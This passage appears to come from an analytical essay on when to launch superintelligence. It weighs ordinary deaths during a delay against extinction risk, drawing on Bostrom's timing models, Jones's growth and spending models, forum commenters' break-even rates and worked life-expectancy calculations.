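Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If risk falls by only 1% a year, the ordinary deaths during a delay outweigh the reduction in risk, so it is best to launch at once even at a risk of 50%. If risk falls by 90% a year, it is best to wait until the risk is down to 1%, which takes less than two years. Waits are longest at intermediate rates. From a starting risk of 50%, the wait peaks at just under ten years, when safety work cuts the risk by 7% or 8% a year.

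Life expectancy often changes little around the best launch date, so the exact waiting times matter less than they may seem to. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, launching at once gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Waiting eight months, the optimal delay, adds less than one year. Waiting ten years reduces life expectancy to about 1,020 years but cuts the extinction risk from 20% to 7%, so even a modest concern for future generations would justify waiting much longer than eight months.

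### Who dies during a delay

The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, because that rate gives the right average of 40 remaining years. The current rate is much lower. Bostrom cites a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of a world population of roughly eight billion. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 remaining years because real deaths are concentrated in old age, and most people alive today are not old yet.

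The difference doesn't affect the 97% threshold, which depends only on the total number of years people have left. It greatly affects the timing of a launch, because about a third as many people die during a short delay as the model assumes. With mortality of 0.8% and safety progress of 10% a year, the formula gives a tolerable launch risk of about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait is then more than ten years instead of eight months. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they get older, so the constant hazard is less misleading for delays of several decades.

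People of different ages also have conflicting interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has a risk of death as low as the model assigns to people after a successful launch. A year's delay does not increase their risk of dying, so they are better off waiting as long as safety research is making progress. Someone with a 10% chance of dying each year should accept a launch at a risk of up to 48%, since they may not live to see a safer one.

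Bostrom recognises this conflict and adds that people who are ill, poor or unhappy also have more to gain from an early launch. Theories of social welfare that give extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually favour an earlier date. He thinks concern for relatives might not change much, because grandparents who want to wait for their grandchildren's sake would be offset by grandchildren who want to hurry for their grandparents' sake.

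He also considers the view that a life is complete after about 70 years, so that further years add little. This would favour a later launch, because the old would gain less from it and the young would still have a full life to lose. He rejects this view, arguing that people see little value in extreme old age mainly because of the illness and loneliness that come with it. Even now, in a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

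### Discounting, better lives and diminishing returns

So far each year of life has counted equally, whether it comes next year or in a thousand years. People who care less about the distant future gain less from a lifespan of 1,400 years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years today, and an ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The break-even risk, at which launching now and never launching are equally good, falls from 97% to 44%.

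A better quality of life has the opposite effect. Bostrom also allows for diminishing returns, so that an extra decade is worth less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. He makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, a typical estimate from health economics. This makes 1,400 years worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. The table shows how these changes affect the best wait when safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year.

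| How future life counts | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life after AGI twice as good | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% discount rate, life twice as good, diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
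| 3% discount rate, life after AGI ten times as good | None | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |

Discounting matters most when safety research is slow. If risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, a 3% discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to waiting 29 years.

A higher discount rate can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch, depending on how good life after AGI is. If it is no better than life today, a higher rate always favours waiting, because the main benefit of a launch lies far in the future. But if it is much better, a higher rate can favour launching earlier, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. With an initial risk of 50%, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life after AGI is as good as life today, but shortens it from 7.7 to 5.7 years if it is twice as good.

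The prospect of a better life after AGI justifies haste only up to a point, because people who want that life also want to survive the launch. With a 3% discount rate and safety progress of 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile at any risk above 34%, however good life after AGI would be.

The estimate of diminishing returns is hard to rely on here, because it comes from studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life. It does explain why few people would accept a coin toss that either doubles their remaining years or kills them. Doubling a life multiplies its value by only 1.67, so an even chance of it is worth less than the life they already have. But the same estimate implies that people should accept a coin toss between death and 1,400 years of life, which many might also refuse.

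### Reaching AGI quickly, then pausing

Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety research advances at a constant rate. He expects it to advance fastest just after AGI exists and before companies deploy it widely, when researchers can test the actual system, and to slow down after that.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives. Risk then falls at a yearly rate of 70% for 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% for the five years after that, and 2% from then on. In total, risk falls by 48% in the first 1.3 years after AGI arrives, and the remaining risk falls by only 23% over the following five years. This is why many of his best pauses last 1.3 years.

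If people could also choose when AGI arrives, they would often do best to build it sooner and pause before deploying it. He sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The table applies his scenario to a starting risk of 50%, counting each year of life equally and keeping his assumed mortality of 2.5%.

| Policy | Launch after | Launch risk | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, no pause | 0 years | 50% | 700 years |
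| AGI in five years, no pause | 5 years | 39% | 762 years |
| AGI in five years, then a pause | 6.3 years | 20% | 960 years |
| AGI now, then a pause | 1.3 years | 26% | 1,002 years |

A pause affects expected lifespan much more than how soon AGI arrives. Pausing adds about 200 years if AGI arrives in five years and about 300 if it arrives now. Reaching AGI now rather than in five years adds about 40 years if a pause follows, but subtracts about 60 if there is no pause.

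Even the 40-year benefit depends on the high assumed death rate. If 0.8% of people die each year and a pause follows AGI, expected lifespan is about 1,070 years with AGI in five years and 1,025 with AGI now. Adding a 3% discount rate and a doubled quality of life makes AGI now slightly better again. Within this model, the case for the pause is therefore fairly robust, but the case for hurrying beforehand depends on small changes in the assumptions. Both depend on a burst of safety progress that nobody has yet been able to measure.

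A pause also requires someone who can carry it out. A company ahead of its rivals could pause and use its lead to work on safety. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because the pause would end by itself when a rival caught up, but he puts the current lead at a few months at most, well short of 1.3 years. A government ban could last longer, but it might drive the work into military projects or less cooperative countries, or become permanent. Because of such problems, he says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

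In another version of the model, decision-makers do not know how dangerous the system is and learn about it from tests, which a riskier system is more likely to fail. Good results bring the launch forward and bad ones delay it. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch by just over a year and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk by 1.5 percentage points. Testing improves the expected outcome in all eight scenarios, but by 4% at most, and only if decision-makers act on the results.

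### Would superintelligence cure ageing?

One commenter on *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* thought its assumption that ageing would be cured about five years after AGI was almost certainly false. Researchers have barely managed to slow ageing in some parts of the body. Experiments on human ageing also take a long time because the participants have to age, so an AI could think of treatments quickly and still have to wait years to find out whether they work.

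Bostrom similarly doubts that AI just short of AGI would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. His basic model leaves out these delays after a successful launch and assumes that mortality falls at once.

If a cure took 20 years on average instead of arriving immediately, the break-even risk would fall only from 97% to 96%, because most people would live to benefit. Whether a cure ever comes matters more, especially to anyone who discounts the future. The table assumes that a successful launch either gives people 1,400 years or leaves their life expectancy at 40 years.

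| Chance that a successful launch leads to a cure | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 44% |
| 80% | 96% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 28% |
| 10% | 77% | 7% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.8% |

Without discounting, a 10% chance of a cure justifies a 77% risk of extinction, because the gain is so large that even a small chance of it outweighs an ordinary lifetime. At a 3% discount rate, the same chance justifies a risk of only 7%. A sceptic about life extension who still thinks a cure is possible can therefore reject the high thresholds only by also giving less weight to years in the distant future.

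A cure might also reach very few people. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would live for 1,400 years. This would add less than five hours to the average person's life expectancy, so it could justify almost no risk. Another reader objected that the model treats death as the worst possible outcome, even though whoever controls a superintelligence might use it to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would lower every threshold by an amount that depends on how likely and how bad they are.

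### Other routes to a longer life

People might learn to slow ageing without superintelligence, which would give them more time to wait for a safe launch. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, the tolerable launch risk in the constant-hazard model would fall from 19% to 8%, assuming safety progress of 10% a year. With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait would grow from 9.4 to 17 years.

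Bostrom tests a more extreme case, in which mortality falls to its post-launch level as soon as AGI exists, before anyone deploys it. If AGI is available immediately and the starting risk is 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3% discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5%. People who know that a breakthrough is coming can expect to survive a longer delay, so the prospect of new treatments affects the best pause even before they arrive. AI systems close to AGI might instead make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people to create biological weapons. This would shorten the best pause.

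A critic in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that the paper examines the effects of a medical breakthrough but never estimates how likely one is. The main tables therefore assume that mortality stays as it is until the launch, which makes waiting look worse than it would if they included the chance of better medicine. The criticism is fair, but it matters mainly for long delays, since new treatments are unlikely to change death rates much within a year or two, though they could over several decades.

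Other readers brought up cryonics, the practice of preserving people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. If it worked and many people used it, death before the launch would no longer be final, and delay would do much less harm. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He thought there was a fair chance that existing preservation methods work, but pointed out that hardly anyone uses them. He added that longevity medicine has progressed slowly so far but that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he took as another reason for any pause to come late.

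### Could the launch be postponed forever?

Another objection, raised by a reader, is that people who recalculate the best date each year might never launch. Suppose the model gives a wait of three years. A year later, new people have been born and the average person again has 40 years left, so the reader expected the model to give three years again, that year and every year after.

In the basic model, recalculating the best wait later does not postpone the launch, because the wait depends on the current risk as well as on life expectancy. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After one year, the risk is 45% and the best wait is 8.4 years, so the launch date stays the same unless safety research falls behind.

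The objection does apply to part of the diminishing-returns model, in which the first few days of remaining life are extremely valuable. With a risk of 20% that falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait in that model is three days. Three days later, the risk has hardly changed and people again count only their future days, so the best wait is another three days. People who followed the model literally would keep putting off the launch.

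Bostrom describes two ways delay could become endless. People tend to put off an immediate danger even when they have agreed to face it. The decision-makers may also always be fairly young and healthy, so each new group has its own reasons to wait. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but is more concerned about cases where a single dominant company or an international body with wide discretion is in control.

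### Equal scores for different choices

A model that counts only expected years of life cannot distinguish a 97% chance that everyone dies from the certain death of 97% of people. A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* pointed to a footnote saying that the risk of doom can be read as the expected share of the population that dies. Killing 97% of humanity so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would then score the same as a launch with a 97% risk of doom. Most people would find that trade horrifying, and the reader argued that the launch is even worse, because the trade would at least leave survivors who could have children.

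Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only that life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. A lottery would also leave some people with far longer lives than others, which many would consider unfair in itself.

The reader answered that the more detailed models have the same problem at lower percentages. For example, if risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the timing model favours launching when the risk is still 32%. The arithmetic is correct, and Bostrom's reply appeals to moral considerations that his models leave out. Anyone who accepts those considerations has a reason to treat the thresholds as one input to a decision rather than as limits on acceptable risk.

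In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that the paper counts people's wellbeing but largely ignores what they want. Many people care about what happens after their own deaths, and he expects most would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence, and criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. He also points out that the paper sometimes favours an immediate launch at a risk of 95%, though this happens only if safety research makes no progress.

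Replying to similar complaints from readers, Bostrom said that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct all things considered, but that it may form part of a more plausible view. He added that patients make the final decision about surgery but can still benefit from an analysis of the odds. Haggstrom had anticipated this kind of defence and holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving consideration of future generations for later. Haggstrom's own claim about what most people would refuse is a guess, but a survey could test it.

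## What a year of delay is worth

People need an exchange rate between time and risk to decide whether an earlier date for advanced AI is good or bad news. This rate can be expressed as the smallest cut in extinction risk that would make a year's delay worthwhile. Someone whose rate is one percentage point would accept a year's delay that lowered the risk from 10% to 8.5%, but not one that lowered it only to 9.5%. The rate depends largely on whose lives a person counts, so better measurements of AI cannot determine it.

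### Deaths during a delay

In December 2025, a forum writer compared the deaths during a ten-year pause with the deaths from AI that the pause might prevent. The writer assumed 60 million ordinary deaths a year and a constant population of 8 billion. Without a pause, AGI would arrive in 40 years and have a 10% chance of killing everyone. With a pause, it would arrive in 50 years and the risk would be halved.

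| | No pause | Ten-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deaths before AGI | 40 × 60 million = 2.4 billion | 50 × 60 million = 3.0 billion |
| Expected deaths from AGI | 10% × 8 billion = 0.8 billion | 5% × 8 billion = 0.4 billion |
| Total | 3.2 billion | 3.4 billion |

The pause results in a net loss of 200 million lives. The 40-year wait doesn't affect this result, because the same 2.4 billion deaths are counted on both sides of the comparison. To break even, the pause would have to lower the risk by 7.5 percentage points (600 million divided by 8 billion), or 0.75 points for each year of delay.

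The writer also valued humanity's survival separately from the lives of the people who would die. Because the pause lowers the chance of extinction by five percentage points, it would break even if humanity's survival were worth another 4 billion lives. The writer would put 100 times as much effort into preventing 200 million deaths as into preventing a painless end to humanity, which implies that survival is worth only about 2 million lives.

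Another forum post puts a money value on delay and reaches the opposite conclusion. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimates that another $300 million would save about 30,000 lives, or very roughly one day of life for every 50 cents. The post assumes at least a 10% chance that AGI kills everyone and rounds the population up to 10 billion. A one-day delay would then add an expected 10% × 10^10, or one billion, days of life, worth about $500 million at GiveWell's rate.

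Both calculations start from a 10% risk, but they make opposite assumptions about what happens if AGI goes well. The December calculation assumes that AGI ends ordinary deaths, so it counts every death during a pause as a loss. The money estimate leaves out longer lives, so a delay costs almost nothing. The money estimate also counts the time people live before an extinction, which the December calculation leaves out. One reader objected that if a pause only postponed an inevitable extinction by ten years, counting deaths would show 600 million extra deaths and none of the 80 billion years of life gained.

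Whether a delay adds or loses life overall depends on how much longer AGI would let people live. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of causing extinction, with or without a delay. Delaying it by one day gives 8 billion people an extra day in those 10% of cases, an expected gain of 800 million days, or about 2.2 million years. But about 170,000 people die each day, and AGI would have saved them in the other 90% of cases, so the delay loses an expected 153,000 lives. The gain and the loss are equal if each of those people would otherwise have lived about 14 more years. If they would have lived the 1,400 years that Bostrom assumes, the delay loses about 100 times as much life as it adds. If they would have lived only a few more years, the delay adds more life than it loses, even without any safety progress.

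The $500 million figure also depends on the value placed on a day of life. A reader pointed out that GiveWell's 50 cents reflects how cheaply charities can save lives in poor countries, and that people in rich countries pay far more to live longer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) values a year of life for an average American at about $250,000, or $685 a day. At that value, the same billion days would be worth $685 billion.

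### Growth at the risk of extinction

Advanced AI might also make people much richer. Jones models a society that chooses how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of extinction, δ. After T years, consumption per person has grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The society does best to stop when

v = g/δ

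Here g is the growth rate and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a proportion g but exposes lives worth v to a risk of δ. The size of the population and the length of the future affect the gain and the expected loss equally, so they cancel out. For an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, v is now about 6. It rises as people get richer and extra money matters less to them.

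If δ is 1%, the society should run the AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. The time this takes depends on γ, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | Best time to run the AI | Growth in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
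| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

If δ is 2% instead, g/δ is only 5, which is already below the current value of v, so the society should never run the AI at any of these values of γ. Jones describes both values of δ as "completely made up", so the model is useful mainly for showing how sensitive the answer is to its assumptions.

People become so cautious at a γ of 2 because there is a limit to how much consumption can improve their lives. On Jones's numbers, even infinite consumption would make a year of life only about 17% better than it is now, so people have little reason to risk extinction for it.

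Longer lives can reverse this result. In a second model, launching AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, compared with 2% annual growth without AI. AI may also halve mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk at which launching is better than never launching.

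| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Additional years of life don't lose value as they accumulate, the way additional dollars do. After allowing for births, Jones discounts the future by 1% a year. With mortality of 1%, a life is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years, and with mortality of 0.5% it is worth 67. Going from 50 to 67 justifies a 25% risk of death even if nobody gets richer, which accounts for most of the 27% to 30% in the lower rows.

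Giving more weight to the future can make the society more or less cautious, depending on whether AI lowers mortality. In Jones's case of infinite consumption with γ at 2, lowering the discount rate from 1% to −0.45% reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if AI does not affect mortality, because extinction would destroy more of what people value. If AI halves mortality, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. The 91% depends partly on the assumption of a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster forever once mortality falls. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of at most 50%.

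Like Bostrom's 97% threshold, these limits leave out the option of launching later, which Jones acknowledges may be better if safety work is still lowering the risk. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, allows for a pause. The original code had an error, and in the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

### Spending money instead of time

A society can also try to lower the risk by spending more on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that US government agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP) in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

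In the main example, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and an amount equal to one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This calculation counts only people already alive. Including one future generation of the same size raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP a year.

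Jones also ran 10 million simulations with a wide range of inputs, including a risk between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce. Under Jones's equations, with the other inputs from the main example, it is best to spend nothing once the risk is below about 0.25%.

Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given amount of money removes, so the exact percentages mean little. The comparison still matters for anyone considering a delay, because if money can buy the same reduction in risk, people don't have to wait longer for new medicines to get it.

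### People who do not exist yet

In a well-known 2003 argument, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters far more for future generations than settling space sooner, even though delay loses an enormous number of potential lives. The group of galaxies around our own contains roughly 10^13 stars, and if 10 billion people could live around each, that makes 10^23 people. By this estimate, every second of delay in settling those stars loses more than ten trillion potential lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years would lose at most about 1% of the possible future, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. The break-even reduction in risk is less than one in a billion for each year of delay.

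This rate depends on how long humanity would last if it survived AI. If every future year is equally valuable and a year's delay loses one of them, the delay breaks even when it lowers the risk from AI by 1/L, where L is the expected number of future years. If L is a billion, the break-even reduction is one in a billion. But if humanity also faced a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, it could expect only about 400 more years, and the break-even reduction would be 0.25 percentage points. Bostrom's conclusion therefore holds only if extinction risk becomes very low after advanced AI arrives and stays low.

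An advocate of faster AI development gives two other reasons to reject the argument for delay based on the very distant future. One is that nobody can predict a policy's effects over billions of years, when experts cannot even agree on what a housing policy will do over the next 20 or 30. Hardly anyone would support a devastating war because of its calculated benefits in the very distant future. The other is that AI systems that destroyed humanity might build a civilisation and settle the galaxies themselves, whereas an asteroid could leave a dead planet. The advocate would still accept a year's delay to lower extinction risk by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by only one point, because nearly a billion people might die in the meantime.

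The objection about prediction is weaker for extinction than for housing policy, because the effects of extinction are permanent. It is stronger against the claim that a delay would permanently lower the risk, since a delay might only postpone the danger. The argument about AI successors depends on how valuable their civilisation would be. People who think it would be worth much less than a human one still have a strong reason to prevent extinction.

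In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object to using the argument to guide governments. If future generations matter as much as it implies, the present generation should make extreme sacrifices for even small reductions in existential risk, which a democratic government could not ask of its citizens. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's 15.8% is an example, since it excludes benefits to future generations.

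### The rates people give

Some people have stated their own exchange rates, several in the online discussion of Katja Grace's *Winning the power to lose* (2025). The table lists those rates alongside the ones implied by the arguments above.

| Source of the rate | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Logan Riggs, counting people now alive equally | 1 |
| December 2025 calculation | 0.75 |
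| Ryan Greenblatt, including other dangers during the delay | About 0.1 |
| A commenter called habryka, guessing what society would endorse | About 0.01 |
| Greenblatt, leaving out other dangers | 0.002 |
| Bostrom's 2003 argument | Less than 0.0000001 |

Riggs's rate comes from the share of people who die each year, which he rounds to 1%. He added that someone who cared mostly about their own young children would accept a year's delay to reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or possibly 0.02, since children are unlikely to die during that year.

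Greenblatt's two rates differ because a war or pandemic during a delay might put less careful people in charge of AI development. He put the chance of such a shock at around 1% a year. His 0.1 therefore partly reflects how he thinks delay affects risk, while the 0.002 is closer to a pure preference. He was also considering existential risk, which he distinguishes from extinction.

These commenters disagreed about what most people would accept. Habryka doubted that any government would knowingly take a 0.1% risk of extinction to get AGI a year earlier. Matthew Barnett, who favours faster development, thought the common-sense rate was closer to one percentage point of risk per year, because societies spend far more on health care than on preventing extinction. Greenblatt replied that societies also spend little on research into ageing, so their spending doesn't show that they are desperate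 to live much longer.

Expected lifespans may be a poor guide to what people would accept. David Patterson, another commenter, imagined injecting a friend's six-year-old daughter with something that had a 10% chance of killing her and a 50% chance of letting her live to 200. The injection would raise her life expectancy, but almost any parent would be furious.

A critic of the one-point rate argued that a society that accepted a 1% risk of extinction every year to avoid delay would probably be extinct within a century, since its chance of surviving 100 such years is 0.99^100, or 37%. Greenblatt answered that the choice would not keep coming up, because after advanced AI arrives there may be few other ways to gain very long lives by risking human extinction.

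Whether a delay meets these break-even rates depends on how much it would lower the risk. Greenblatt thought a well-timed five-year pause could halve it. Riggs put the risk at about 10%, so halving it would remove five percentage points over five years, or one point a year, which is exactly his break-even rate. Barnett put the chance that AI directly causes extinction within 30 years at about 4%. Halving that would remove 0.4 points a year, which is below Riggs's rate but four times Greenblatt's rate of 0.1. Barnett doubts that a pause would lower the risk nearly that much, because he thinks AI becomes safer mainly through real-world use. If a five-year pause removed only a twentieth of a 4% risk, it would lower the risk by 0.04 points a year, enough to meet habryka's rate but not Greenblatt's.

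## A worked calculation from speedup to lifespan

Suppose superintelligence is four years away at the old pace of AI research. If the pace is twice that today and doubles every year, the wait shrinks to about 1.25 years, as in the earlier table of arrival times. The example below calculates how that change affects the risk of extinction and the number of years people can expect to live. Its inputs are round numbers chosen to illustrate the mechanism, not forecasts, and other plausible values reverse the result.

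### The formula

If superintelligence arrives after T years and developers launch it at once, expected remaining life is

L(T) = (1 − e^(−m₀T))/m₀ + e^(−m₀T) × (1 − P(T))/m₁

This is Bostrom's timing model from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the time until launch, T, set by the pace of research instead of chosen by a decision-maker. The first term is the average time people live before the launch, and the second is the average time they live after it. A person's chance of living until the launch is e^(−m₀T). The yearly risks of death are Bostrom's, 1/40 before the launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 after a successful one (m₁). The launch risk is P(T) = 0.3 × e^(−λT), which is 30% for a launch today and falls at the rate of safety progress, λ.

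The value of m₁ matches current data closely. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) gives an American's chance of dying between the ages of 20 and 21 as 0.0714%, or 1 in 1,400. The value of m₀ fits much less well, and correcting it changes the answer considerably.

### From an earlier date to a shorter life

In the main case, λ is 10% and safety work continues at its old pace, so an earlier launch leaves less time for it.

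| | Launch after 4 years | Launch after 1.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of living until the launch | 90.5% | 96.9% |
| Risk of extinction at launch | 20.1% | 26.5% |
| Chance of living until the launch and surviving it | 72.3% | 71.3% |
| Average years lived before the launch | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Average years lived after the launch | 1,012 | 998 |
| **Expected remaining life** | **1,016 years** | **999 years** |

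Fewer people die while waiting, but more die in the launch. These effects nearly cancel, so the chance of surviving both falls by only one percentage point. Because survivors can expect to live 1,400 years, that drop lowers expected lifespan by about 14 years. The other three years of the loss come from the shorter wait, which gives people less time to live before the launch.

Changing one input at a time gives very different results.

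| Case | Extinction risk, 4 years → 1.25 years | Expected life, 4 years → 1.25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 20.1% → 26.5% | 1,016 → 999 |
| Slower safety progress (λ = 2%) | 27.7% → 29.3% | 920 → 961 |
| Safety work speeds up as much as AI research | 20.1% → 20.1% | 1,016 → 1,085 |
| Survivors live only 60 more years | 20.1% → 26.5% | 47.2 → 44.0 |
| A person with 10 years left without AI | 20.1% → 26.5% | 753 → 910 |

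With slow safety progress, the earlier launch raises both the risk of extinction and life expectancy. Waiting almost three more years would lower the risk by less than two percentage points, while more than 6% of people would die in that time. A reader told about only one of these effects could therefore easily be wrong about the other.

In the third case, researchers fit four years of safety work into 1.25 years, working 3.2 times as fast on average. In the main case, the earlier launch breaks even if safety work goes just 1.4 times as fast as before, because the speedup only has to make up for the small net loss.

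Without AI, people would have 40 years left to live. They would have 47.2 years if AI arrives in four years and 44.0 if it arrives in 1.25. The speedup therefore cuts the benefit of AI from 7.2 years to 4.0, a loss of almost half.

### When a delay lengthens life

The sign of the effect follows from the slope of L(T). Because P falls at a rate of λP a year, the derivative is

L′(T) = e^(−m₀T) × [1 + (λP − m₀(1 − P))/m₁]

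The factor outside the brackets is always positive, so L rises with T when the brackets are positive. Multiplying them by m₁ gives the rule. A short delay lengthens expected life when

λP + m₁ > m₀(1 − P)

This is a rearranged form of Bostrom's condition for the best launch date. The left side is the yearly benefit of waiting, which comes from safety work and from being alive during the wait. The right side is the yearly loss from ordinary deaths.

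In the main case, for a launch after 1.25 years, the left side is 2.7% and the right side is 1.8%, so a delay helps. By year four, the left side has fallen to 2.1% and the right side has risen to 2.0%. They become equal after 4.3 years, the best launch date in this example. With λ at 2%, the left side is only 0.7% at 1.25 years and the right side is still 1.8%, so a delay shortens life.

The rule describes a small change in the launch date, but a speedup can move the date by years. As T increases, P falls, so the left side shrinks and the right side grows. If the rule holds at the later of two dates, it also holds at every date in between, and the later launch gives the longer expected life. If it fails at the earlier date, the earlier launch is better. If it holds at the earlier date but fails at the later one, a forecaster has to calculate L for both. With the other inputs of the main case,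 launching after 1.25 years gives the same expected life as launching after 4 years if λ is about 7.3%.

A smaller medical gain favours waiting because it makes m₁ larger. If survivors live only 60 more years, m₁ is 1.7%. Even with λ at 2%, the left side at 1.25 years is then 2.3%, which exceeds the right side. Launching earlier therefore shortens expected life from 43.1 to 42.4 years, instead of lengthening it by 41 years. It neither lengthens nor shortens expected life when survivors can expect to live about 82 more years.

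The calculation for humanity's survival uses the yearly background risk of extinction in place of m₀ and omits m₁. With a background risk of 0.1% and λ at 2%, the earlier launch lowers humanity's chance of survival from 72.0% to 70.7% but raises the average person's expected life from 920 to 961 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder found this kind of conflict worrying because selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier launches than humanity should.

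The conflict can be less severe in practice because life expectancy changes slowly near the best date. One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, this sacrifice lengthens the best wait from eight months to 11 years. In the main case here, it would allow a wait of nearly 15 years, by which time the risk of extinction would be about 7%.

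### Replacing the constant death rate

A constant 2.5% annual risk of death gives the right remaining life expectancy but greatly overstates the risk of dying in the next few years. Americans aged 41 live another 40.1 years on average, according to Arias and colleagues, but have only a 0.23% chance of dying within a year. Over ten years, 97.1% of people that age survive, compared with 77.9% under the constant rate.

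The next table uses the US death rates for each age until the launch and leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Years left without AI | Expected life if λ = 10%, 4 years → 1.25 years | Expected life if λ = 2%, 4 years → 1.25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 59.7 | 1,119 → 1,030 | 1,013 → 991 |
| 41 | 0.23% | 40.1 | 1,111 → 1,028 | 1,006 → 989 |
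| 65 | 1.3% | 19.7 | 1,060 → 1,014 | 960 → 976 |
| 79 | 4.1% | 10.0 | 918 → 977 | 832 → 940 |

For the 41-year-old, the loss in the main case grows from 17 years to 84. With λ at 2%, a gain of 41 years becomes a loss of 17. Few people of that age would die during the longer wait, so an earlier launch would save few of them. Even if safety work sped up as much as AI research, the earlier date would add only about five years to their expected life. For the earlier launch to break even, safety work would have to go 3.1 times as fast as before, rather than 1.4 times.

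The earlier launch starts to benefit the average American at about age 74 if λ is 10%, and at about age 58 if λ is 2%. These ages would be lower for people in poor health. The 79-year-old still gains from the earlier launch, but the gain is 58 years, compared with 157 under the constant rate for someone with ten years left.

INED's *All countries*, a table from France's institute for demographic studies, gives a worldwide death rate of 7.7 per 1,000 people a year, or 0.77%. At that rate, the earlier launch lowers expected life from 1,088 to 1,021 years if λ is 10%, and from 986 to 982 years if λ is 2%. The second difference is so small that slight changes in the other inputs could reverse its sign. A constant death rate is likely to fit even less well in future, because the United Nations expects more than half of all deaths to occur at age 80 or later by the late 2050s, up from 17% in 1995.

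When the date changes by only a few years, actual death rates are the better choice. The constant rate is still useful because its formula is simple enough to check by hand.

### Which inputs matter most

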